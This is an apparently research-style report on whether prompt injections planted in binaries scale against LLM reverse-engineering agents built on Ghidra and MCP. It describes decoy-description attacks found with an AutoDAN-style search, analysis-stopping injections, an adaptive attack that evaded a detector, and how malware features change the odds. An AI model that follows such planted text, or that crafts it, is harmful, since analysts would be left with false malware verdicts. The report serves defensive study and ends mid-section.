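# Do prompt-injection attacks on AI-assisted software analysis scale to larger and more complex programs?

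## How AI-assisted software analysis works and how a program can mislead it

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Security analysts use it to judge suspicious files, since malicious software (malware) seldom comes with source code. The analyst usually has a binary, a compiled program in the machine code that a processor executes. Static analysis means examining the binary without running it, dynamic analysis means observing it as it runs, and hybrid analysis combines the two.

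Much of this is slow, repetitive reading, and analysts have begun to hand part of it to large language models. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes how automated tools that explain a program's code in seconds gave way to setups where a commercial model takes part in a live analysis, calling tools and sometimes running commands on the analyst's machine. An analysis agent is a language model that calls tools in this way and reports what a program does.

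This arrangement is vulnerable because whoever wrote the binary also wrote some of the text that the agent reads. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, May 2026) showed on four tiny programs that planted text can lead an agent to describe behaviour the program does not have. That result does not establish how well the attack would work with large programs or real malware. Following one file through the whole process helps show what might change with size.

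### From machine code to a report

Suppose an unknown executable arrives as an e-mail attachment. The file is a long series of numbers. Some encode instructions for the processor, and others encode data, such as the messages the program displays. A disassembler translates each instruction into a short line of assembly language, which might copy a value, compare two values, or jump to another address. Assembly language is tiring to read because a loop that the programmer wrote in three lines may fill a page.

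A decompiler goes further and reconstructs approximate source code, usually in the style of the programming language C. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, both disassembles and decompiles programs. According to the NSA (2019), it first translates a processor's instructions into its own intermediate language, P-code. The decompiler works from P-code, so it can support many kinds of processor. The training organisation SANS, which teaches malware analysis with Ghidra, treats decompiled code as a complement to the disassembly rather than a replacement for it. The current documentation, NSA's *Ghidra*, also lists debugging, emulation, scripting and a mode that runs without a user at the screen.

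The decompiler's output only approximates the original source code. If a programmer wrote `total = price * quantity; // before tax`, the decompiler might produce `iVar1 = param_1 * param_2;`. This keeps the arithmetic but loses the variable names and the comment, so the reader has to work out from the surrounding code that the calculation involves money.

Ghidra can also list the strings in a file, which are runs of readable characters in its data. Analysts look at these early because a web address or an error message may hint at the program's purpose before they read any code. But strings are weak evidence. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *When Binaries Talk Back* that a string may be data the program never uses, and that a constant in decompiled code does not show that the program behaves as the constant suggests.

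A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs a way to operate Ghidra. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, provides one. Anthropic donated MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2025, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). MCP is now widely used, and in July 2026 the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

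Under MCP, the application the analyst uses is the host, and a separate program, the server, provides the tools. One such server, *GhidraMCP*, lets a model use Ghidra to decompile the binary and list its functions and those it imports from the operating system. A similar server, *pyghidra-mcp*, adds cross-references (the places in the code that use a given function or string), a graph of which functions call which, and searches over names, strings and code.

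The analysis then runs as a loop. The host gets a list of tools from the server and passes it to the model with the analyst's request, such as to explain what the attachment does. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its target, such as the program's main function. The server carries out the call and returns the decompiled function as text. The host appends that text to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces another call, perhaps for a function that the main function uses. The loop ends when the model writes a report instead of a call.

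The *Tools* (2026) section of the Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which to use based on the context and the user's prompts. The protocol does not prescribe an order or a minimum level of coverage. In a program with thousands of functions, an agent may open only some of them, and its report then depends on which ones it opened.

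The agent's context window is the maximum amount of text that its model can process at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window has to hold more than the code because, as Crawford and colleagues note, the host resends the entire conversation with every query, including its own lengthy standing instructions and the tool descriptions. Their setup needed a window of about 20,000 tokens even for very small programs, and they expected longer source code to need more. When a program does not fit, the usual remedy is to split the code into chunks and have the model read them one after another. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, argue that a model reading in chunks loses track of sequences of steps that run through the whole program, and of functions and variables that the current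 chunk uses but does not define.

### How the program's text reaches the model

A language model receives the host's standing instructions, the analyst's request, its own earlier output and the decompiled code as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Chat formats mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. However, the marks are also tokens, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned and can fail.

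Prompt injection exploits this. In a direct injection, the person typing the query tries to get an undesired response from the model. In an indirect injection, someone places text in material the model will read later, such as a web page, e-mail or document, so that the model treats it as an instruction or a trusted record. Here, that material is the program under analysis. In this report, "injected text" means the text planted in the program, and "host program" means the program that contains it, whose real behaviour the attacker wants to hide. The term is unrelated to the host application in MCP.

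Models can often tell developers' instructions apart from outside input. When Check Point Research gave two commercial models a malware prototype containing injected text, both carried on with the analysis. Crawford and colleagues attribute the weakness to combining instructions and input that the model can't tell apart, but this is too strong for at least some models and some injections. In practice, it matters how often models fail to separate the two and under what conditions.

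The attack can work even when Ghidra functions correctly, because an agent may wrongly extend its trust in the tool to the text that the tool passes along. Santos-Grueiro separates the reliability of the tool and its extraction from the control, authority and evidential value of the extracted text. A trusted tool may extract a string correctly, but the program's author still controls what the string says, and the string has no authority to direct the analysis. How much the string proves about the program's behaviour is a separate question. For example, if a tool logs a message that a running program sends, the log is good evidence that the program sent the message, but no evidence that the message is true.

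Injected text can mislead an agent without giving it commands, and a filter that looks for commands would miss such text. Santos-Grueiro describes how a single planted string can appear in a list of strings, in the decompiled code and in a summary field, and how an agent may then count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

Two safeguards in the MCP specification seem relevant to this problem but do not fit it well. The first is that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. But a call to decompile a function is harmless, and the person approving it has not yet seen the text it will return. The second requires servers to sanitise the output of their tools, but a decompiler that removed odd-looking strings would be removing evidence the analyst wants to see.

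### Compiled programs, scripts and packing

The form of a program determines which text an attacker can put in front of the agent. Source code can contain comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect what the program does. A compiler discards them when it produces machine code, and no decompiler can recover them. The compiler does keep strings that the program uses. If a program prints an error message, for example, the characters of that message must be in the file when it runs, and Ghidra shows them wherever the code refers to them. Text that the program never uses may not reach the decompiler, because most compilers drop unused variables, according to Crawford and colleagues. Other text the author controls, such as function names, can also survive unless the author strips it out.

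A script is a program that its users run from source, in a language such as Python or JavaScript. No compilation step removes the comments, so an agent that opens the file reads all of them. An attacker has far more room in a script than in a binary, because a comment can be any length, can appear anywhere in the file, and cannot break the program. Crawford and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which injections in the comments of source files misled AI-assisted programming tools. Results on scripts can show how a model responds to misleading text beside a large amount of code, but they apply only partly to binaries because they leave out compilation and decompilation.

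Packing makes binaries harder to analyse. A packed program contains its real code and text in compressed or encrypted form, plus a small routine that unpacks them when the program runs. Static analysis reveals only the routine and a block of seemingly meaningless data. Radey and colleagues describe a related difficulty with programs that load further code while running, some of it encrypted or downloaded, so that many behaviours appear only at run time. Every agent in their review works from decompiled code, and none reads raw machine code. An agent therefore has little to analyse when the decompiler has no intelligible code to translate.

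Packing hides incriminating code from the agent, but it hides any injected text in the packed part just as well. Injected text can take effect only if it lies outside the packed part, or if the agent, or someone working with it, unpacks the program first. Encrypting individual strings has the same effect on a smaller scale, and most of the strings in the prototype that Check Point Research examined were encrypted.

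### Two aims of an attack

A false-description attack is meant to make the agent finish its analysis and deliver a normal-looking report of behaviour that the program does not have. The May 2026 demonstration was an attack of this type. An analysis-stopping attack is meant to make the agent refuse, abort or skip the task, so it does not need to misdescribe the program. Santos-Grueiro cites a report of Mac malware named Gaslight, whose injected text was meant to steer AI-assisted triage (the first quick sorting of suspicious files) away from analysis.

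The two can overlap. Crawford and colleagues considered text that would end the analysis after the main function, leaving the other functions unread. They thought this option was more fragile, because the agent might look at the other functions anyway, and even a hasty human reader would find a very simple report on a large file odd. Attackers may also want to do damage beyond causing a wrong or missing report, such as getting an agent to run harmful commands. Radey and colleagues raise this danger for agents that execute the programs they study.

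Comparisons of results need to distinguish attacks that stop an analysis from attacks that produce a false report. A refusal is visible, so an organisation can send every refused file to a person, but a plausible false report gives no sign that the file needs review. A high success rate at stopping analyses does not measure how often the same agent would accept a false account of the program.

### A misled model and a misled organisation

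Companies seldom rely on an agent's report alone to stop malicious files. Security products compare files with signatures, patterns taken from known malware. Sandboxes run a suspicious program on an isolated machine and record what it does. Neither method depends on a language model's reading of the program's text, so a sentence that misleads the agent does not change their results. Human analysts also check programs, and Crawford and colleagues concede that a person reading the code would easily notice their long, pointless string and suspect malice.

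They had automated systems in mind, and they say the attacker gains if the system misidentifies the program or if people stop relying on the system and go back to checking by hand, so that they lose the time automation was supposed to save. The damage depends on the agent's role. Check Point Research worried most about a model that makes the final verdict and may also run commands. An agent that drafts notes for an analyst who has the decompiled code open is a much smaller risk. Radey and colleagues find both arrangements in use among agents that run programs as well as read them. Some leave execution to a human, which is slow, and others work alone, which leaves them more exposed to programs built to deceive them. An experiment that tests only the agent measures how often it is deceived, but not how often that leads to a missed infection, which depends on everything else the organisation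 does.

### The open question

Crawford and colleagues end their paper by saying they had not established how broadly the attack carries over to other language models, including leading commercial ones, or how well it scales to "much more complex and potentially malicious programs".

Each part contains more than one question. An attack might reach a new model by transfer, which means that text built for one model also works on another, or the attacker might build new text for the new model. Failure to transfer is only weak evidence that new text would fail too. Complexity and malice are also separate properties. An accounting package can have tens of thousands of functions and harm nobody, while a malicious program may need only a few lines to delete a user's files. A larger program gives the agent more to read and the injected text more to explain away, whereas malice affects what the agent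 looks for. Malware authors are also more likely to pack their programs.

The two parts also interact, since a newer model may be both harder to fool and better at navigating a large program. Because language model outputs vary from run to run, one success on one complex program would show only that the attack can work there. The useful measurement is how the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker intended, changes as programs grow while the model and the type of attack stay the same.

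## Experiments on small compiled programs

In May 2026, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, reported the first measurements of false-description attacks on compiled programs. They ran two sets of experiments, one on four programs and one on twenty. None of the programs had more than two functions of its own. The results are only a rough starting point for judging whether the attacks scale, because the samples are small and the programs are very similar.

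### Four programs and two models

Crawford and colleagues used AI to write four simple sample programs in C and compiled them into binaries. Two had only a main function, which is where a C program starts, and the other two had one additional function. The host application was Cline, a tool for AI-assisted coding, and GhidraMCP connected it to Ghidra. The model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it) with about eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

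Each attack paired the host program with a decoy, a harmless program that does something else. The injected text was meant to make the agent ignore the real decompiled code and describe the decoy instead. To find wording that worked, the researchers adapted AutoDAN, an automated search that others had developed to make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The search tries many wordings and keeps those that make the wanted answer most probable. In the example the researchers describe, a response counted as a success only if it described the decoy's behaviour and omitted the host's.

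The experiment used Qwen3-8B because it suited the attacker's tools. AutoDAN's search runs on a single graphics processor, which limits it to models of about this size, and few models that small had a context window large enough for the whole conversation. Analysts may well use a stronger model.

The attack succeeded on all four programs:

| Functions | What the program did | What the agent reported |
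|---|---|---|
| One | Printed "Hello, World!" | Printed the first ten Fibonacci numbers |
| One | Checked whether a particular file existed and, if not, created it and wrote text in it | Added two numbers typed by the user |
| Two | Added two fixed numbers and printed whether the sum was greater than 10 | Compared two fixed temperatures and printed whether the weather was cold or warm |
| Two | Calculated a factorial | Averaged the values in an array |

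Crawford and colleagues then gave the same four files to an agent running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with roughly fifteen times as many parameters. They had not run the search against this model, but it too described the decoy in all four cases. The version they published in June 2026, in the proceedings of the European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security, reports the same results.

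The experiment had no matched controls, which would be versions of the same programs with harmless text of similar size and position in place of the injected text. Such controls show whether any long, odd string would have confused the agent. Santos-Grueiro later included them in a benchmark called RARE-Bench. Their absence matters little here because the false reports are so specific. An agent that was only confused would be unlikely to report the Fibonacci sequence, and the decoy is the obvious source. This reasoning is weaker for large programs, because agents make more mistakes of their own and a wrong report is less clearly the result of the injected text.

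All four attacks replaced one harmless behaviour with another. The program that creates a file comes closest to something a malware analyst would investigate, but even that is ordinary behaviour. An agent might be harder to persuade when the code deletes backups or sends passwords to a remote server, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Evidence the larger model explained away

GPT-OSS-120B did more checking than Qwen3-8B. It called an additional tool and found the strings that both the host program and the decoy print. In the first program, it listed "Hello, World!" among the printed strings but still concluded that the program prints Fibonacci numbers. In one of the two-function files, it attributed the host program's strings to the reuse of older code. Its list of printed strings did not include the injected text, and nothing in its report indicated that this text existed.

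The agent had already fetched the decompiled main function, which contained the instruction that prints the greeting. It could have used this instruction to reject the false explanation about old code, but did not. The explanation is reasonable in general, since programs do contain strings they never use, but the instruction was better evidence than the string.

This matters for scale because a larger program usually contains more evidence against a false description. These cases show that finding some of that evidence is not enough to make this model suspicious, but they don't show how much would be. An agent that explains away one leftover greeting may react differently to three hundred functions unrelated to the program it has just described.

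The search counted an attack as successful only if the response left out the program's real behaviour, so a response that quoted the greeting would not have counted. The attack against GPT-OSS-120B on that program therefore succeeded only if the agent is judged by its conclusion and the list of strings is disregarded. That is a fair way to judge an automated system that acts on the conclusion, but a human who read the whole output would have had a clue to the real behaviour.

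### Twenty beginners' programs

In the follow-up, two of the three researchers took C programs from public collections for beginners and produced 20 attacked binaries, 16 with one function and four with two. All 20 attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B, the model they had used to build the attacks, and 13 (65%) succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B.

The search keeps going until it finds text that misleads Qwen3-8B, so a high success rate on Qwen3-8B is partly a result of the procedure. That rate shows that an attacker who can run the target model, or an identical copy, can usually find text that works on programs of this kind. The 65% rate instead measures, for one pair of models, the chance that a particular piece of injected text will mislead a model the attacker has never tried.

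An attacker with enough hardware to search against GPT-OSS-120B directly might do better than 65%. Crawford and colleagues write that the search and the analysis should ideally use the same model, but theirs used different ones. The two models also use different chat formats, which the researchers suggest may have affected the results.

The attack is also sensitive to small changes in the injected text. When the researchers altered only the text's formatting and recompiled the programs, success fell from 20 of 20 to 8 of 20 on Qwen3-8B, and from 13 to 10 on GPT-OSS-120B. They interpret the smaller drop as a sign that the larger model recognises variations more flexibly, and so is easier to mislead with slightly altered text. This may be right, but a difference of three programs in 20 could easily be chance. The drop on Qwen3-8B is much stronger evidence, and suggests that the search had found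 text fitted so closely to one model that small changes can make it fail.

Generalising from one model to others is a common weakness in this field. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, call this the surrogate fallacy and found it, wholly or in part, in 47% of the 72 papers on language models and security that they reviewed. They also made 1,000 prompt-based attempts per model to extract a secret that the model was supposed to keep. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on another version released under the same general name.

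Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, also affected the results. Attempts to extract the secret from one copy of CodeLlama, an open-weight coding model, succeeded about 18% of the time at full precision and 70% at the coarsest setting. These rates do not carry over to attacks that make a model misdescribe a program, which is a different task. The variation still matters because Crawford and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in LM Studio, an application for running models locally, and did not report the quantisation level. Another team could download "the same" model and get a different success rate.

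### How much the counts can support

The usual formula for error bars assigns no uncertainty to four successes in four attempts. It estimates the standard error of a success rate *p* from *n* trials as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When every trial succeeds, *p* is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula also performs poorly in less extreme cases and usually overstates the precision of small evaluations.

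A better method is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which gives the range of true success rates compatible with the result. If the attack works on a share *p* of programs like these, the chance that it succeeds on all four is *p*⁴. At *p* = 0.40 this chance is about 2.5%, the conventional cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval. The true rate could therefore be as low as about 40%.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays reliable with few trials. The newer *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson over the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. With 15 yes-or-no outcomes, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 96% of the time with Wilson and 69% with the bootstrap.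 The table gives exact and Wilson intervals, calculated from the published counts.

| Result | Observed | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, on either model | 4 of 4 | 40–100% | 51–100% |
| Follow-up, on the model used to build the attack | 20 of 20 | 83–100% | 84–100% |
| Follow-up, transfer to GPT-OSS-120B | 13 of 20 | 41–85% | 43–82% |

The two transfer results are compatible. If the true success rate were 65%, four successes in four attempts would happen about 18% of the time (0.65⁴). The larger number of programs in the follow-up can explain why some failures appeared, even if the beginners' programs were no harder and the first four were not especially well chosen.

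Even these intervals overstate the evidence from the first experiment, because they assume that the cases are independent. Crawford and colleagues did not run a new search for the two-function programs. They reused framing text that had already worked on the one-function programs, and set up the attacks to fit a string-length limit and to match the decoy's functions to the host's. If the second pair added no independent information, the result would be two out of two, with a lower bound of only 16% (arithmetic). The actual evidence is equivalent to somewhere between two and four independent cases. Testing the same files on a second model does not produce eight independent cases either. Bowyer and colleagues find that even when the usual formula is adjusted for clusters of related cases, it fails on small data sets.

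Framing text found for one program also worked in others that had different behaviour and a different decoy. An attacker may therefore not need a new search for every program, which would reduce the work needed for larger attacks. Two examples are weak evidence for this, but it is the most encouraging result for an attacker in the first experiment.

Reports also vary from run to run, but Crawford and colleagues give only one outcome for each file and model. Their results could list a file as a success whether it misleads the agent nine times in ten or half the time.

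The data provide almost no evidence about the effect of program size. In the first experiment, the attack succeeded on two of two one-function programs and two of two two-function programs. Each result has an exact confidence interval from 16% to 100%, so the true success rate could double or halve between the two sizes without the experiment detecting it. Testing more programs would narrow the intervals, but the more serious problem is that going from one function to two is too small a step to reveal a trend that might appear at fifty or five thousand functions.

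### A detector and its false alarms

The follow-up also tested a defence, a neural network trained to classify the output of Ghidra's tools as malicious or benign. It flagged the lists of strings from all 20 attacked programs, but only 15 of 24 functions in the decompiled code. This is probably because injected text stands out more in a list of short strings than among lines of code, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

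The count by function does not show how many attacked programs would escape detection. Four programs had two functions each, so the 15 flagged functions belong to between 11 and 15 programs, which leaves between five and nine attacked programs with no flagged function. The researchers also report a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 100%, but the test contained only attacked programs, so no alarm could be false.

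An adaptive attack, revised with knowledge of the defence, still succeeded on 13 of the 20 programs while the detector classified the decompiled code as benign.

For large programs, false alarms may be as serious a problem as missed attacks. The researchers evaluated the detector on a separate test set that did include harmless items. They report a recall (the share of malicious items it caught) of 1.000, a precision of 0.833 and an accuracy of 0.976. The underlying counts follow by arithmetic:

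- A precision of 0.833 is five sixths, which fits five correct alarms and one false one.
- A recall of 1.000 means that the detector missed nothing, so the set contained five malicious items.
- The false alarm is then the only error, and one error with an accuracy of 0.976 fits a set of 41 items.

This leaves 36 harmless items with one false alarm among them, a rate of 2.8%. The researchers also tested a simpler filter, which looks for fixed patterns, on the same set. Its recall of 0.600, precision of 1.000 and accuracy of 0.951 are consistent with these counts if it caught three of five malicious items, raised no false alarms, and classified 39 of 41 items correctly. A larger set with the same proportions would also fit, but the false-alarm rate would be the same.

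A false-alarm rate of one in 36 becomes a problem when the detector has to examine many functions in the same program. If it scans each function separately and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless program with *n* functions is 1 − (35/36)ⁿ. By this formula, the chance is about 5% for two functions, about 50% for 25, and 99.6% for 200, where five or six false alarms would be expected. Almost every harmless program of that size would look suspicious, so an alarm would give the analyst almost no information.

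A program with two hundred functions is not large. *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit* (2025) compares simple malicious code written in many languages and built with different compilers. The C versions contained from 15 to 436 functions, depending on the compiler. Most of the extra code in a small binary does not come from the program's author. In a set of malware whose source code was available, *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) counts up to 40 times as many functions in the binaries as in the source, mainly because of compiler-added helper functions and code from linked libraries. A detector could skip library functions it recognises, or scan only the functions that the agent opens. Either would reduce the chances for error but leave some text unscanned.

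The 99.6% figure illustrates how errors accumulate and is not a forecast. It is based on only one false alarm in 36, and the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.07% to 14.5%. At the lower end, a harmless program with 200 functions would raise an alarm about 13% of the time. The test set may also have mixed lists of strings with decompiled functions, which may have different error rates. Errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. If one library's coding style sets off the detector, alarms will cluster in programs that use that library, and the share of harmless programs with at least one alarm would be lower than the formula gives.

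Scanning only the list of strings avoids the repeated tests, and the detector performed best on that list. However, large programs have much longer lists, and the detector's results come from tiny programs. Even if its false-alarm rate of one in 36 holds, most of its alarms could be false. If one file in a hundred contains injected text, the detector would raise one correct alarm and nearly three false ones per 100 files. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a detector by its error rate without considering how rare its target is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about as many false alarms as correct ones when harmless items outnumber attacks a hundred to one.

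To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% in a harmless program with 200 functions, a function-by-function detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 3,900 functions, again assuming independent errors. That is well below the rates Erbacher (2022) gives for machine-learning systems that detect network intrusions in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, which are around one in a hundred for most systems and near one in a thousand for rare exceptions. Demonstrating the lower rate would also take far more data than the follow-up had. Even with no false alarms, a test would need roughly 11,700 harmless functions to bring the 95% upper bound down to one in 3,900 (arithmetic).

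## How size and structure could help or hinder an attack

Crawford and colleagues report several constraints on their attack. As a program grows, some of these tighten, others loosen, and at least one affects the defender as much as the attacker. The existing experiments stop at two functions, so any conclusion about larger programs is a prediction.

### What the reported limits mean for larger programs

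Ghidra's decompiler cuts strings off after 2,048 characters, or about forty lines of fifty characters. Crawford and colleagues report that when this removes part of the injected text, the attack fails and the model may detect the attempt. The limit also restricted how complex their decoy could be, because the injected text had to contain both the decoy's decompiled code and the framing around it.

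The 2,048-character cap on a decoy stays the same however large the host program is. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) had models classify Windows programs as malicious or harmless from Ghidra's output. One backdoor, malware that gives an attacker remote access, grew from 187 kilobytes as a binary to about 2.5 megabytes when decompiled. A decoy of the maximum length is less than a thousandth of the decompiled size. One string can replace a greeting with a Fibonacci program, but it is too short to hold a believable substitute for the whole backdoor.

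This constraint therefore tightens as programs grow, but mainly for attacks that supply a complete fake decompilation. A short false claim about a program needs far less room. The limit also applies to one view in one tool. An analyst writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center found that Ghidra's disassembly listing showed only about the first forty characters of a string, and went back to the decompiler window to read it. An agent working from such a listing would see only the start of a long injected text.

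The context window is a problem for both attackers and defenders. The small programs needed about 20,000 tokens. At three to four characters per token, the decompiled backdoor alone would take roughly 600,000 to 800,000 tokens, or thirty to forty times as many. Chawla and Prasad could use only about 240 of the 428 malicious programs and 365 of the 991 harmless ones in one of their collections, because the decompiled text often exceeded the models' limits.

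Each step of the automated search takes more computation in a longer conversation, because the search has to test every candidate text inside the full conversation. The attacker also has more trouble predicting that conversation, since an agent can read two functions in only a few orders, but with two hundred the material before the injected text will differ from run to run. Changes in formatting alone were enough to break many of the attacks on Qwen3-8B, so a text fitted to one conversation should work less reliably in a large program. However, a large program may also make the agent easier to mislead, because an agent that cannot hold the whole program has to skip, split or summarise it.

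The remaining two constraints concern the program's structure. The attack changes how the agent reads a function but does not change the program's structure, so Crawford and colleagues put injected text in each function of their two-function programs and gave the decoy the same number of functions with the same names. If the decoy calls a function that does not exist, the agent may behave unpredictably or discover the attack. If the host program has a function that the decoy does not cover, the report will be inconsistent.

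Both requirements get harder to meet as programs grow. The number of texts grows in proportion to the number of functions, but the number of relationships between functions can grow faster. Two functions form one pair, while fifty form 1,225. Most pairs in a real program never call each other, but the false account has to fit those that do. An agent can check whether it fits separately from the code. For example, angr's *MCP Server*, which connects models to another program-analysis framework, has tools that provide the call graph, cross-references and the list of imported functions.

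The requirement to match functions may be less strict than it sounds, because the decoys had to match only the functions the researchers had written, not those the compiler added. In a larger program, the number of functions to match is also smaller than the total and depends on which ones the agent opens and takes into account.

### A simple probability model

Suppose a false account holds only if the agent misdescribes each of *n* functions, and each injected text works with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is 0.95ⁿ.

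If text meant to stop the analysis works only 5% of the time and the agent reads it *n* times, the chance that it fails every time is 0.95ⁿ. The chance that it works at least once is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Functions or encounters (*n*) | False description works in every function | Analysis stops at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 14 | 49% | 51% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |
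| 200 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

The attack that is far more reliable on one function is the less reliable of the two across fourteen functions. An attacker who wanted a 90% chance of success across fifty functions would need each false-description text to work about 99.8% of the time.

The 95% and 5% are illustrative, and the real rates could be much lower. If the 65% transfer rate from the follow-up study applied to each function, the chance of misdescribing ten out of ten functions would be about 1%.

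In these figures, *n* is the size of the program, which is reasonable only if the agent reads everything. Suppose a program has 200 functions, ten of which reveal what it really does, and an agent opens twenty functions at random. On average, it will open one revealing function. If only the revealing functions matter, the false account survives about 95% of the time, nearly the same as in a program with one function. If the agent finds and opens all ten, this falls to 60%. If the injected text has to work in all twenty randomly opened functions, revealing or not, the false account survives 36% of the time.

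The same example shows how a large program can make an injection attack look more effective than it is. The agent that picks functions at random opens none of the ten revealing ones in 34% of runs. It would miss the malicious behaviour in those runs even without injected text.

### When the attempts are not independent

If one model reads fifty functions in one session, the results are unlikely to be independent, because the model is the same and the attacker may use the same framing in every function, as Crawford and colleagues did in their two-function programs. A false description also stays in the conversation as context for what the agent reads next, so a model that accepts the first text may be more likely to accept the second.

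This kind of dependence can greatly change the result. Suppose the framing works on every function in 90% of programs and on half the functions in the other 10%. The average success rate per function is still 95%, but the chance of misdescribing all fifty functions is 90%, compared with 8% if the functions were independent.

For attacks that aim to stop the analysis, the same dependence has the opposite effect. Suppose the text stops the agent at half of all encounters in 10% of programs, and never stops it in the rest. The average is again 5% per encounter, but fifty encounters now give about a 10% chance of stopping the analysis, compared with 92% if encounters were independent. This is because in 90% of programs, every encounter repeats an attempt that cannot work. Santos-Grueiro warns against treating several views of one planted string as separate evidence, and they should not be counted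 as independent attempts either.

Attempts can also undermine one another. Fifty long, similar passages in unrelated functions look much stranger than one. If the chance of success starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point with each function, the chance of succeeding on all ten of the first ten functions is 37%, compared with 60% if it stayed at 95%. Discovery may also undo earlier successes, since an agent that recognises one injected text can go back to the functions it has already described.

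The agent's suspicion would hurt repeated attempts to stop the analysis even more. If each failure halves the chance that the next attempt will work, the total chance of success never rises above about 10%, no matter how many times the agent reads the text.

Both small-program studies count successes by program, so their results do not show which kind of dependence is stronger. The assumption about dependence matters more than the exact success rate per function. With the same average rate of 95%, the chance of a complete false description across fifty functions could be anywhere from below 8% to about 95%. The upper figure applies if the texts in a program all succeed or all fail together.

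The model also doesn't account for when an attack succeeds. A text that stops the analysis at the first function helps the attacker much more than one that stops it at the fortieth, but both count as successes in the model. At 5% per encounter, such a text needs about fourteen encounters to have an even chance of working. By then the agent may have read the incriminating code, and a host that saves the agent's notes could still give the analyst something useful.

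### How features of real malware change the prediction

Real malware differs from the test programs in more than its number of functions. The table below gives a prediction for each of several common features, assuming the agent reads the program without running it.

| Feature | Injected text | Malicious code | Contradictions of a false account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped names | Stays readable | Harder to recognise | Fewer |
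| Scrambled control flow | Stays readable | Hard to follow | Fewer that the agent can use |
| Library code | Stays readable | Buried among harmless functions | More, if the libraries do not fit the account |
| Packing | Hidden if packed | Hidden until someone unpacks it | Few before unpacking, more afterwards |
| Encrypted strings | Hidden if encrypted | Partly hidden | Fewer in the list of strings |
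| Several stages | Visible only in stages that contain it | Later stages missing | More, if the analyst obtains the later stages |
| C++ | Stays readable | Some calls hard to trace | More, if class names survive |
| Rust | Depends on the tool | Buried in library code | More, if function names survive |
| Go | Depends on the tool | Buried in library code | More, since function names usually survive |

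Stripping a program removes its function and variable names, which are some of the easiest evidence against a false account. For example, a function named after file encryption would contradict a false report about temperatures, but in a stripped program Ghidra shows only a label based on the function's address. Stripping can also hinder the attacker, because these labels can change when the program is recompiled, and a decoy that refers to other functions by label may then stop matching the program.

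Scrambled control flow probably favours the attacker more. Control flow is the order in which a program's instructions run, and malware authors often complicate it to slow analysts down. Radey and colleagues cite tests in which two common methods each reduced a decompiling language model's success by more than 70%. Neither method makes strings harder to read, so a false explanation placed in a string stays clear while the agent can barely follow the code around it. The agent may well rely on the explanation instead of the code.

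Library code could help or hinder an attack. If the agent recognises it, the agent can concentrate on the functions the program's author wrote. Otherwise, it will spend much of its effort on harmless functions. Radey and colleagues describe a system that removes familiar open-source code before the model reads the rest, but they warn that this may fail on unfamiliar software. Libraries can also be a clue that a program does more than it claims, since one that supposedly only averages numbers has no obvious need for networking and encryption libraries. It is uncertain how much such clues help the agent, because GPT-OSS-120B explained away leftover strings in a tiny program.

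### Hidden code and missing stages

Packing, encrypted strings and payloads loaded in later stages hide malicious code, and any of them can cause an agent to miss it even without an injection. That makes it hard to tell how much effect injected text has. If an agent finds nothing suspicious in a packed program that contains injected text, it might also have found nothing without that text.

A simple filter should find injected text more easily in malware that hides all its other strings than in a program full of ordinary messages, because the injected text may be one of the few long readable passages in the file. Malware can keep its server addresses and commands from appearing as ordinary text by encrypting them or, as Tripwire's *Ghidra 101 Decoding Stack Strings* describes, by assembling them from values scattered among the instructions as the program runs.

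Malware that runs in several stages may be more like the small test programs than its total size suggests. The first stage may do little more than fetch or decrypt the next, and could have only a handful of functions that matter, so a false description would have a good chance of success under the probability model. But this stage also contains less to misdescribe, and an analyst who obtains the next stage can compare it with the report on the first. A false account of the whole attack would have to hold up in every stage the analyst recovers.

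### Programs written in C++, Rust and Go

Crawford and colleagues expect the attack to work with any compiled language because Ghidra translates every binary into C. That is reasonable for the form of the output, but languages also store strings differently, and the attack depends on a string reaching the model intact.

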